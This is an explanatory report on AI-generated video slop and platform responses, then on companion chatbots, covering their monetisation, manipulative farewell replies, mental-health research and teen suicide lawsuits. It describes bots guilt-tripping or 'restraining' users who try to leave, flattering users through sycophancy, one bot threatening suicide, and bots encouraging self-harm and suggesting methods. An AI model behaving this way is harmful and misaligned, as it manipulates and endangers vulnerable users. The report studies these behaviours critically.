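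The drop on a real platform is much smaller than in the laboratory. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2026) combined eight experiments with TikTok data from after the company introduced its disclosure rule. Across 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts, those with a disclosure got 7 to 8% fewer likes, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. The gap makes sense because participants in an experiment read the label, while people scrolling often do not. Wessel says that, by Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of its users engaged with its AI labels.

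Carney and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker bond between viewer and creator, partly because viewers assume that the creator put in less effort. However, Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study in which disclosure increased engagement with short videos even though viewers thought less of their quality.

A maker who cares only about income will disclose AI use if the expected penalty for hiding it outweighs the engagement they would lose by disclosing. Platforms left about two-thirds of realistic fakes on sensitive subjects unlabelled, so the chance of a penalty is probably low, and X has no disclosure rule. Better automatic labelling would weaken the incentive to hide AI use, because the label would appear anyway.

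### Closing channels and cutting off payments

Some platforms have gone beyond labels. In January 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels with 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion lifetime views, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. YouTube acted under its "inauthentic content" policy, which covers mass-produced and repetitive videos, and in July it clarified which videos cannot earn money. LinkedIn now uses software to reduce slop in recommendations, and Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed, in August.

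Compare the Cloud's headline, *Seven platforms, one rule*, overstates the trend. The article reports that three of the seven platforms restrict AI content, while Google, Meta and TikTok mainly require disclosure and Reddit leaves the decision to each forum's moderators. It also reports that Meta has automatically labelled AI-made advertisements since June and does not let advertisers opt out.

The 16 channels that YouTube closed had views equal to about 7% of the 63 billion that Kapwing found on 278 slop-only channels. Closing a channel removes its videos and audience, but its makers can open new accounts, and many already run several. TikTok removed 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, but that is weak evidence about slop because fake accounts don't necessarily post AI content. Tubefilter's *TikTok’s AI labels might not be effective* (2026) expresses doubt that TikTok's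 measures will achieve much while AI videos remain easy and profitable to post.

Withholding payment could do more, but it has to reach a large share of successful clips. Suppose a one-minute AI video costs $3 to generate, one in five becomes a hit, and each hit earns $43. The maker spends $15 per hit, so YouTube would have to withhold payment from about two-thirds of the hits before the maker lost money. A maker with one hit in fourteen spends $42 per hit, and losing even a few payments would make the work unprofitable. Demonetisation would therefore drive out barely profitable makers first and leave the most successful ones in business.

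Loss of ad money would also have less effect on TikTok than on YouTube, because few AI clips on TikTok qualify for payment. Makers who earn from courses, sponsors or scams would lose only the part of their income that comes from the platform.

The most encouraging evidence is that AI music gets few streams on Deezer, which does not recommend it. But Deezer has not published a comparison with a period or group of users for which it did recommend AI music, so nobody can say how much the rule contributes. Video platforms could easily test a similar rule by withholding slop from a random group of users and measuring what they watched instead.

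### Letting viewers turn it down

TikTok has been testing a control that lets users choose how much AI content appears in their feeds, but there is no public measurement of its effect. Few other platforms offer a similar control. Pinterest and DeviantArt have settings that reduce AI content, but a writer for The Verge who tried them still saw many posts that looked AI-made, according to AI Directory.

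Any such control can remove only what the platform has identified. If AI clips make up a share a of a feed, and the platform recognises a share c of them and hides every one, the share that remains is

remaining share = a × (1 − c) / (1 − a × c)

In a feed that is 20% AI, a platform that recognises a third of the AI clips would reduce their share to about 14%, and one that recognises 58% would reduce it to a little under 10%. A user who has asked for less AI may also trust the remaining clips too much, since they include the AI clips the platform failed to recognise.

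## How do companion bots attract, hold and charge their users?

Companion companies need the same people to come back for months, while slop makers need a few seconds of attention from a huge audience. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, defines the product as a lasting character in a continuing relationship, whereas a session with a general assistant ends once it answers a question. Companies create this continuity by adding fairly ordinary software to a language model. They make money from subscriptions, virtual currency and advertisements.

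### How the product works

Every companion bot starts with a written description of a character. The user fills this in or picks a character somebody else has made. Each time the user sends a message, the app gives the language model the description, the recent conversation and the new message, and the model writes what the character might reply. The same model can play a shy librarian for one user and a vampire for another.

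For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts on five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) in November 2025. They explored the features, bought subscriptions and then cancelled them, recording every screen. Replika opens with a long survey about the user's wishes and mental health, and shows the character in a room that the user can furnish. Paradot gives its characters a job, a home city and a photo gallery.

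A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an app can bring up a birthday from last spring only if it has stored the date and adds it to the model's input. Linky, Nomi and Replika made misleading claims about what their characters could do, such as having "infinite" memory. Paradot told the tester that the character was creating memories, then showed an offer to upgrade when the tester clicked to read them. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Nika AI produces a journal entry about a conversation once it passes fifty exchanges (Chen and Hiniker, 2026, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*). Both kinds of entry are generated text, and the characters do nothing while the app is closed.

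A company can also train the model further on users' ratings or behaviour. People tend to rate agreeable and flattering replies highly, so training on ratings makes the bot more agreeable, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A company could also train the model to favour replies that keep people chatting. Outsiders can rarely tell which method a company has used.

Apps also start conversations. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and did not make clear which came from AI characters and which from people. A user had to find at least four settings on two screens to stop them. Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for turning on notifications. Other bots expressed worry when the user had been away.

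Linky, Paradot and Replika also give users a score for their relationship with the character. In Paradot, users earn "relationship points" that raise their level, and in all three apps higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". The score gives people a reason to log in even when they have nothing to talk about.

### What users pay for

Most of the big apps have a free version and charge for extras such as pictures, voice calls, better replies or romance. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested sell virtual currency, which hides how much real money users are spending and often leaves them with a balance too small to spend without buying more. Linky sells chances to draw cards of varying rarity, which is a form of gambling. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others.

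The apps also use the character to sell. Replika puts the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacts happily when the user buys something for it. Linky gives out its free daily currency on the subscription screen, so users see the offer whenever they collect it. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement each time the user opens a chat.

ByteDance's Chinese companion app, Maoxiang, charges in small amounts, much as mobile games and serial novels do. A subscription costs 25 yuan (about $3.60) a month. Users can also buy the app's currency, "cat food", at 100 units for one yuan, and some story chapters cost extra. One user spent nearly 1,000 yuan (about $140) in three months, according to *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

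The way a company charges affects how much it gains from long conversations:

monthly profit per user = subscription + messages × (income per message − computing cost per message)

A company that shows advertisements or sells virtual currency can earn money from each message. Under a flat subscription, extra messages add costs but no immediate revenue, although users who chat more may be more likely to renew. A cheap commercial model costs about a tenth of a cent per reply. At that price, a free user who gets 100 replies a day costs the company $3 a month.

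### The market

Character.AI, the best-known companion service, had plenty of users but could not cover its costs. According to *Counterfeit Companionship*, Claypool's (2026) report for the campaign group Public Citizen, the company reported 20 million monthly users at its height, who averaged as much as 93 minutes a day, 18 minutes more than TikTok's users. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with about 12 million users. Its subscription income had peaked at $2.8 million, apparently in a single month, while computing had cost as much as $10 million a month. That income works out to 14 to 23 cents per user, assuming 12 to 20 million users.

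Lawsuits added to Character.ai's losses, but the company acknowledged that its business would have been unsustainable without them, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. It had tried to cut the cost of running its product. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The platform was still running when the company announced its bankruptcy filing, but it will close if no buyer wants to keep it going, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

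Maoxiang's revenue suggests that an app with a smaller audience can earn more. In the first quarter of 2026 it earned more than any other generative AI app on iPhones in China. It has had between 1 and 3 million monthly users, while ByteDance's general chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users. Maoxiang has taken over $22 million through Apple's store since March 2024, excluding Android and advertising revenue. Its users spend an average of 14.8 minutes a day on it, compared with 93 minutes for Character.AI, but the two averages may cover different groups. Counting only people active on a given day gives a higher average than including inactive users.

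Companion apps across the wider market have many downloads but earn little money. The app analytics company Appfigures counted 337 revenue-earning companion apps in July 2025. Customers had downloaded such apps 118 million times in 2024, and Appfigures expected revenue of more than $120 million in 2025, or about $360,000 per app. Rauh and colleagues report growth from 16 active apps in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in 2025, but these figures probably aren't comparable. Appfigures found that more than a third of the 337 apps were new in 2025, which leaves up to about 220 from earlier years, compared with the 86 reported for 2024. The 2022 and 2024 figures may count new releases.

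Other well-known apps include PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, which offer many characters and carry advertising. Lovey-Dovey, a Japanese product for women, earned more than any other companion app in 2025, according to Claypool, although two-thirds of the users that Appfigures counted were men. xAI sells animated companions, including a sexualised anime girl called Ani, to paying subscribers of its Grok chatbot. Meta offers AI characters free on Facebook and Instagram.

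People also grow attached to chatbots not sold as companions. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained about losing it that the company restored it for paying customers. Any count of companion apps therefore misses some of the people who use chatbots for companionship.

### Teenagers and romance

There is no reliable public figure for the share of companion users who are minors. Appfigures found that 65% of users were between 18 and 24, but its data exclude everyone under 18. Surveys of teenagers don't supply the figure either, because they measure the share of teenagers who use companions.

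The claim that three-quarters of American teenagers have tried an AI companion comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents on media. Of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, 72% had used one at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Only 33% used them for social purposes, which included practising conversation, emotional support, role-play, friendship and romance.

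The survey must have counted a broad range of chatbots as companions. There are roughly 21 million Americans of that age, so 52% would be about 11 million regular users, more than half the monthly users Character.AI claimed worldwide. Many of these teenagers were probably thinking of general chatbots or of characters inside apps such as Snapchat and Instagram. The same caution applies to a 2025 global survey, cited by Rauh and colleagues, in which 70.5% of respondents said they had used AI for emotional support.

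Still, a third of the American teenagers had chosen to discuss something important with a bot instead of a person. About 21% found these conversations as satisfying as talking with real friends, and 10% found them more satisfying. In a survey of 1,000 teenagers by the British non-profit Internet Matters, 12% of companion users said they had nobody else to talk to. The share was 23% among vulnerable children, including those with disabilities or special educational needs.

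Estimates of romantic use vary even more, from about half of Replika users in one study to under 4% in a sample of Character.AI users. Both could be right, but neither applies to the whole market, because the two products attract people for different reasons. Replika offers a single companion and sells romance as a paid feature, while Character.AI offers millions of characters made by users, many of them for games, stories and jokes.

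In a survey of 1,800 American school pupils by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 19% reported romantic relationships with AI. Claypool presents this as the pupils' own use, but the survey's other questions asked about "they or a friend". If this one did too, the share of pupils who had such a relationship themselves could be much lower, since several may have been thinking of the same friend.

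### What happens when a user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how companion bots hold their users. It first checks whether people say goodbye to a chatbot or simply close the app. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. An app can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

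The researchers then audited six apps, with 200 conversations on each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the bot and sent one of several prepared goodbyes. The paper calls these 1,200 "real farewells", but only the bots' replies came from the real apps. Two of the researchers read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics: implying that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, pleading that the bot would suffer if abandoned, demanding an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and using words of physical restraint.

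| App | What it offers | Advertising | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Many characters | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Many characters | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | One companion | No | 31% |
| Character.AI | Many characters, made by users | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Many characters | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | One wellness companion | No | 0% |

The headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps (374 of 1,000 replies). Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. Both averages give each app equal weight, however many people use it, so they do not measure how often real goodbyes are met with manipulation. All the conversations were also very short, so they do not show how a bot replies to someone it has talked to for a year.

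De Freitas and colleagues ran three online experiments to test whether such replies work. The final samples totaled 3,458 American adults (the paper's abstract gives 3,300). In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it.

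| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

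The "up to 14×" increase in messages from manipulation applies only to replies that promise one more thing. People who saw such a reply sent about 3.4 more messages than the control group, an increase of more than 14 times, and stayed 82 seconds longer. The other manipulative replies produced four to seven times as many messages as the neutral one. These ratios are so large partly because the control group sent almost no messages.

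Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after a reply that promised one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words, though not the extra time, as people sent short, irritated answers. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation had ended, so the ratings may partly reflect how the rest of it went. They are weaker evidence about causes than the random assignment of replies.

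The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, and one person told the bot, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". All of these replies count as engagement, although many came from people still trying to leave.

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the promise of one more thing. The promise worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so the bot did not need to build much of a relationship first.

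Only obvious manipulation made people more inclined to quit. The restraint, the pleading and the demand for an answer raised the intention to stop using the app, but the promise of one more thing and the complaint about leaving early did not. The experiment therefore detected no harm to the company from the most effective reply, though people who read a single exchange on a made-up app may react differently from long-term users.

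### Are the bots built to exploit people?

The case for deliberate design is strongest for features that follow fixed rules. Somebody at the company must have chosen to add daily rewards, relationship levels and a currency that only the app accepts, because a language model does not invent these. Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 such "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that benefit the designer at the user's expense, across the five apps. Their definition does not require that the designer intended this, and many of the features are standard in mobile games. Companion apps add something new by tying them to a character who seems to care whether the user comes back.

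The farewell replies are harder to interpret because a model writes them. A developer may have instructed the bot to keep people talking, the model may have learned to do so in training, or it may be imitating clingy lovers in fiction. De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know which explanation is right, or whether the designers are aware of the replies.

Some users want a possessive character, and Linky has a category for them. A bot that grabs the user's arm may be following its description, especially on apps with many characters, where the researchers often picked popular ones at random. That explanation works less well for Replika, which offers one companion and still manipulated users in 31% of farewells. Advertising does not explain the pattern either, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carry ads and Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps.

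A company could also end up with manipulative bots without anyone writing a manipulative line. Suppose it tests two replies to a user's goodbye and keeps whichever holds people longer. In the results above, people stayed for 16 seconds after the neutral reply and 98 seconds after the promise of one more thing, so the company would choose the second. A customer survey would not reveal the problem. A model rewarded for longer conversations could learn the same tactic. The company would still be responsible for choosing time spent as its goal, and for keeping that goal after learning its effects.

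Chen and Hiniker found harsher behaviour by bots in longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with bots when they were aged 18 to 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Bots coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward unasked. Some started unwanted sexual exchanges, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and contacted people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews don't show how common this behaviour is.

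Companies present attachment as a service to lonely people. Replika advertises a companion "who cares", and Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer described the world's billions of lonely people as "a very, very cool problem". Replika's own research found that its heavy users were often dealing with illness, trauma, divorce or the loss of a job, according to a Harvard business case that Claypool cites. The company considered becoming a mental health service but decided against it, and its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, cited the risk that a user might harm themselves. Replika therefore knew that many of its heavy users were vulnerable, which is a reason to take extra care over how its bot responds when they leave. The terms of service of all five companies that Rauh and colleagues examined make users responsible for their own safety.

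Flourish let users leave without pressing them to stay in all 200 test conversations, but its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good, and it sold no premium extras at the time. A fairer test would be for a commercial app such as Replika to give neutral farewells to a random half of its users for several months, then publish how many in each half stayed and paid.

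## Do companion bots harm the people who use them?

Talking to a companion bot usually leaves people less lonely for a short while. In trials lasting two to four weeks, the bots did not improve the average adult's mental health, but they did no measurable harm either. Surveys that followed people for about a year link social use of chatbots with slightly more loneliness or lower well-being, but participants chose how much to use them, so the chatbots may not be the cause. The most serious accusations, about teenagers who died by suicide, come from lawsuits, and none of the trials could have confirmed or refuted them.

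### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence of a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of manipulative farewells, and three colleagues. One experiment randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who talked to the chatbot (a standardised effect of 0.25), and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a person (0.24). YouTube made no clear difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The researchers excluded more than half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a question about how the survey worked, but the results held when they put those people back.

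In a second experiment, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week with a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Each conversation lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, an effect of 0.20. But scores fell by only about a point a day over the week, and at least as fast among the people who never chatted, so most of the relief had evidently worn off by the next day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review of the research, also describes the relief as short-lived and attributes it mainly to the feeling of being heard.

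Users give similar accounts. In Apple's App Store, 19.5% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, and 89% of those were positive, compared with 64% of the other reviews. But people who found no comfort in the app had less reason to stay and review it. De Freitas also cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Nobody can know what those users would have done without Replika, and the same problem affects claims that a chatbot caused a death.

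### Trials lasting two to four weeks

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether daily chatbot use has a lasting effect. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

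De Freitas objects that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the bot remembered earlier conversations. The meeting could explain why the human partners did so well, but not why the bot did no better than writing a daily sentence in a journal. The second objection is stronger, because a bot with no memory might well do worse than a commercial companion.

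In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion bot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

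This trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 78 people in each group, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had done more for their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on a separate 18-item scale of social health did not show this benefit. The same pattern appeared more weakly among the word-game players, some of whom attributed a mind to the game, so part of it may reflect how people answer questionnaires.

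*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with 981 adults over four weeks. The researchers came from MIT and OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the answer. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers assigned each participant one of nine combinations of chatbot and conversation type and let them decide how long to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

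The most informative trial is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to a language model's internal calculations, to make five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In a representative sample of 2,028 British adults, each person talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotions and personal lives or British policy.

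After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions had the same emotional health on average as those who had talked to the cold ones. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect of warmth was very small. Social health, which covered loneliness and social ties, differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

People who discussed their emotions ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off in emotional health than those who discussed policy. The emotion group may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. It ended up about level with another 1,506 people who had only a single conversation at the start of the month, while the policy group did slightly better. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation, so this comparison is weaker than the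 others.

The findings depend heavily on what researchers compare the chatbot with, and on when they ask.

| Chatbot compared with | Straight after talking | After two to four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | About as good | Worse |
| Writing in a journal | Better | No better |
| Another solitary pastime | Better than YouTube | No different from word games |
| A colder chatbot | Slightly better mood | No different |

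The first three results in the middle column come from De Freitas's experiments, including a comparison with journal writing reported in his review. Each result in the last column comes from a single trial. Together, the results in both columns suggest that a companion bot is pleasant to use for 15 minutes but has no proven advantage over other pleasant activities for people who use it for a few weeks.

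### Growing attachment

Kirk and colleagues also looked for early signs of dependence, which can develop when people want something more while enjoying it less. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants found the warm versions less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more engaging.

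People who talked to the warm versions, however, became more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points, and were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, also by about 6 points. They felt more understood too, by 10 points, but that feeling weakened over the month while sadness at parting increased, especially in the last week. Human relationships often lose their early excitement as well, but in a good one the sense of being understood tends to deepen.

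At the end, participants could choose to take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Kirk and colleagues describe people as twice as likely to do this after a month as after a single conversation. But that figure is an odds ratio, corresponding to roughly 44% after a month and 28% after a single conversation.

People grew most attached to moderately warm versions of the AI, and the warmest version put them off. On the researchers' scale, the typical AI model released in 2025 was more than halfway to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. Training on users' ratings could push models closer to that level, because companies often collect ratings after a single conversation, when warmth is most appealing.

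Attachment among established users can be much stronger. In one study De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a beloved pet. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder, and many wrote as if the companion they knew had gone.

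Grief for an AI companion is no more proof of harm than grief for a pet. But a company can change or withdraw a companion at any time, and millions of people may yet have theirs changed or withdrawn at once because of Character.AI's bankruptcy.

### Following people for a year

Trials of a few weeks could miss effects that take longer to appear. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months, without assigning anyone to use a chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. At any one time, 26 to 30% were using chatbots for social purposes, including asking for advice on life decisions.

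Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that those who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. The second link is worrying because it suggests a loop, but it appeared only when they measured isolation with a single question. Chatbot use made no significant difference on a broader measure of social connection. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* is less careful, reporting that small increases in use affected "measures of loneliness" although only one measure showed this.

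*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used the companion service Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 331 were still using chatbots. People who had used the bots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, to use them more for companionship and to tell them more about themselves. Those who kept up such use had slightly lower well-being.

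Zhang and colleagues think bots take time away from people. They estimate the size of this effect by multiplying two links:

indirect effect = (bot use → time with people) × (time with people → well-being)

Heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with others in person (−0.17), and more time with others was associated with higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an estimate that a user whose bot use is one standard deviation more intense would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being because of less time spent with others. The estimated effect of early use on well-being through continued use was −0.02 to −0.03. Both effects are well below 0.1, which already counts as small.

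The study also can't establish the direction of cause, because the researchers measured bot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone who lost a job or fell ill could see fewer friends, feel worse and talk to a bot more, even if the bot did no harm. The models adjust for well-being at the start, but not for events during the year.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty, since 63% of the original group did not return, mostly because they had left the site where the researchers recruited them. Those who came back had been less intensive users and had lower well-being at the start than those who did not. The researchers' standard statistical correction cannot account for differences they did not measure.

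Surveys of other groups have found mixed results. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and that the difference was larger for those with fewer human ties. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study that found higher well-being among users, most clearly among the loneliest.

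A retired widower in Guangzhou and a 27-year-old American who role-plays on Character.AI may well get different things from a chatbot. Among people who used AI for companionship, the Guangzhou survey found more loneliness in those who were emotionally dependent on it. But the survey questioned people only once, so loneliness may have caused the dependence.

What people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults about problematic use a year after a five-week experiment. They defined this as use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of life. People who had stronger motives for using AI a year earlier, whether for company, escape, fun or practical help, reported more problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for more of this link than frequency of use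 did, which is a reason not to treat frequent use as the only warning sign. But the researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may already have had the problem when the year began.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

A trial published in November 2026 took AI away from people who already used it, reversing the usual design. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from other devices.

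Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap was 0.16. The two-week group also met others in person more often. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. The two-week group's mood and wider psychological well-being did not change significantly.

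This is only indirect evidence about companion bots. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. If a chatbot used mainly for work can replace some human contact, a bot offered as a friend might replace more. But it might also replace less, because a lonely person who gives up a companion bot may have no colleague or relative to turn to instead.

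The trial also has weaknesses. Participants knew what they were giving up and may have guessed what the researchers expected. They had all agreed to go without AI for $40 a week, so the sample leaves out anyone who would have refused at that price, perhaps including the most dependent users. In the one-day group, 26% did not complete the final survey of the trial period, compared with 14% in the two-week group.

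### The deaths in the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a Character.AI bot named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother alleged in a lawsuit that he had become more and more preoccupied with the bot and that it had begun abusive and sexual exchanges with him, according to Stanford's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*.

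Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. He first used it for homework and came to treat it as a confidant. His parents allege in a lawsuit that it encouraged and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. ChatGPT is a general assistant, not strictly a companion bot, but he used it much as others use companion bots.

Chat records in such cases are strong evidence of what the user disclosed, what the software replied, how long the conversations went on, and whether the replies included a crisis line. If a bot answered a suicidal message with encouragement, the record proves that a safeguard failed, whatever happened next.

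The records are weaker evidence about why someone died. They leave out most of a teenager's life, including school, family, illness and conversations with friends. Despair may lead a teenager to use a chatbot, so heavy use before a death could be a symptom, a cause or both. Plaintiffs also quote the messages that support their case, and a fair reading needs the whole record, including any replies that urged the user to get help. Even the whole record can't show what would have happened without the app.

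There is also evidence of this behaviour outside lawsuits. Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcast host with no existing mental health condition, was experimenting with the companion app Nomi when his bot, "Erin", encouraged him to kill himself and suggested methods. He reported this to the company, which declined to add stricter controls, citing concerns about censorship. Nowatzki was not physically harmed, but a person in crisis could have received the same messages.

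### Adults posing as teenagers

Researchers at Common Sense Media and two Stanford psychiatrists, Nina Vasan and Darja Djordjevic, posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika to test whether companion apps protect young users. They easily drew out inappropriate replies about sex, self-harm, violence, drugs and racial stereotypes, including on services whose terms limited them to adults. One tester, posing as a girl, said she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the woods. The bot replied that a trip for the two of them sounded like "a fun adventure".

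The testers saw the replies themselves, so these tests are good evidence that the safeguards could fail. They don't reliably show how often real teenagers receive such replies, because the testers were adults looking for problems and Stanford's account does not say how many conversations went well. Vasan infers from how quickly the bad replies appeared that they "aren't rare", but a tester who steers towards dangerous subjects will reach those subjects sooner than most users would. Sending each app a fixed number of scripted crisis messages, as the audit of farewells did with goodbyes, would show which apps respond badly most often.

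Vasan attributes the risk to bots simulating intimacy and tending to agree with whatever the user says. A bot that follows the user's lead may go along with a plan to run away that a friend might challenge. She also warns that teenagers could use bots to avoid the awkward parts of real friendship. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the tests did not follow any teenagers to see whether these harms occurred.

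### What teenagers write about dependence

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), a Drexel University study, examined young users' posts about Character.AI. Some had dropped hobbies, and some were looking for ways to stop using the app. One wrote, "My obsession with a character is taking over my life." Another, aged 14, said they were addicted to the app and determined to change. A third said they had once been a confident straight-A student but now felt exhausted and detached.

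A larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026), analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and sorted them into 53 topics. Users described comfort, recognition, a place to explore their identity and a chance to rehearse relationships. They also described emotional dependence, bots taking the place of friends, and disruption to their schoolwork and social lives.

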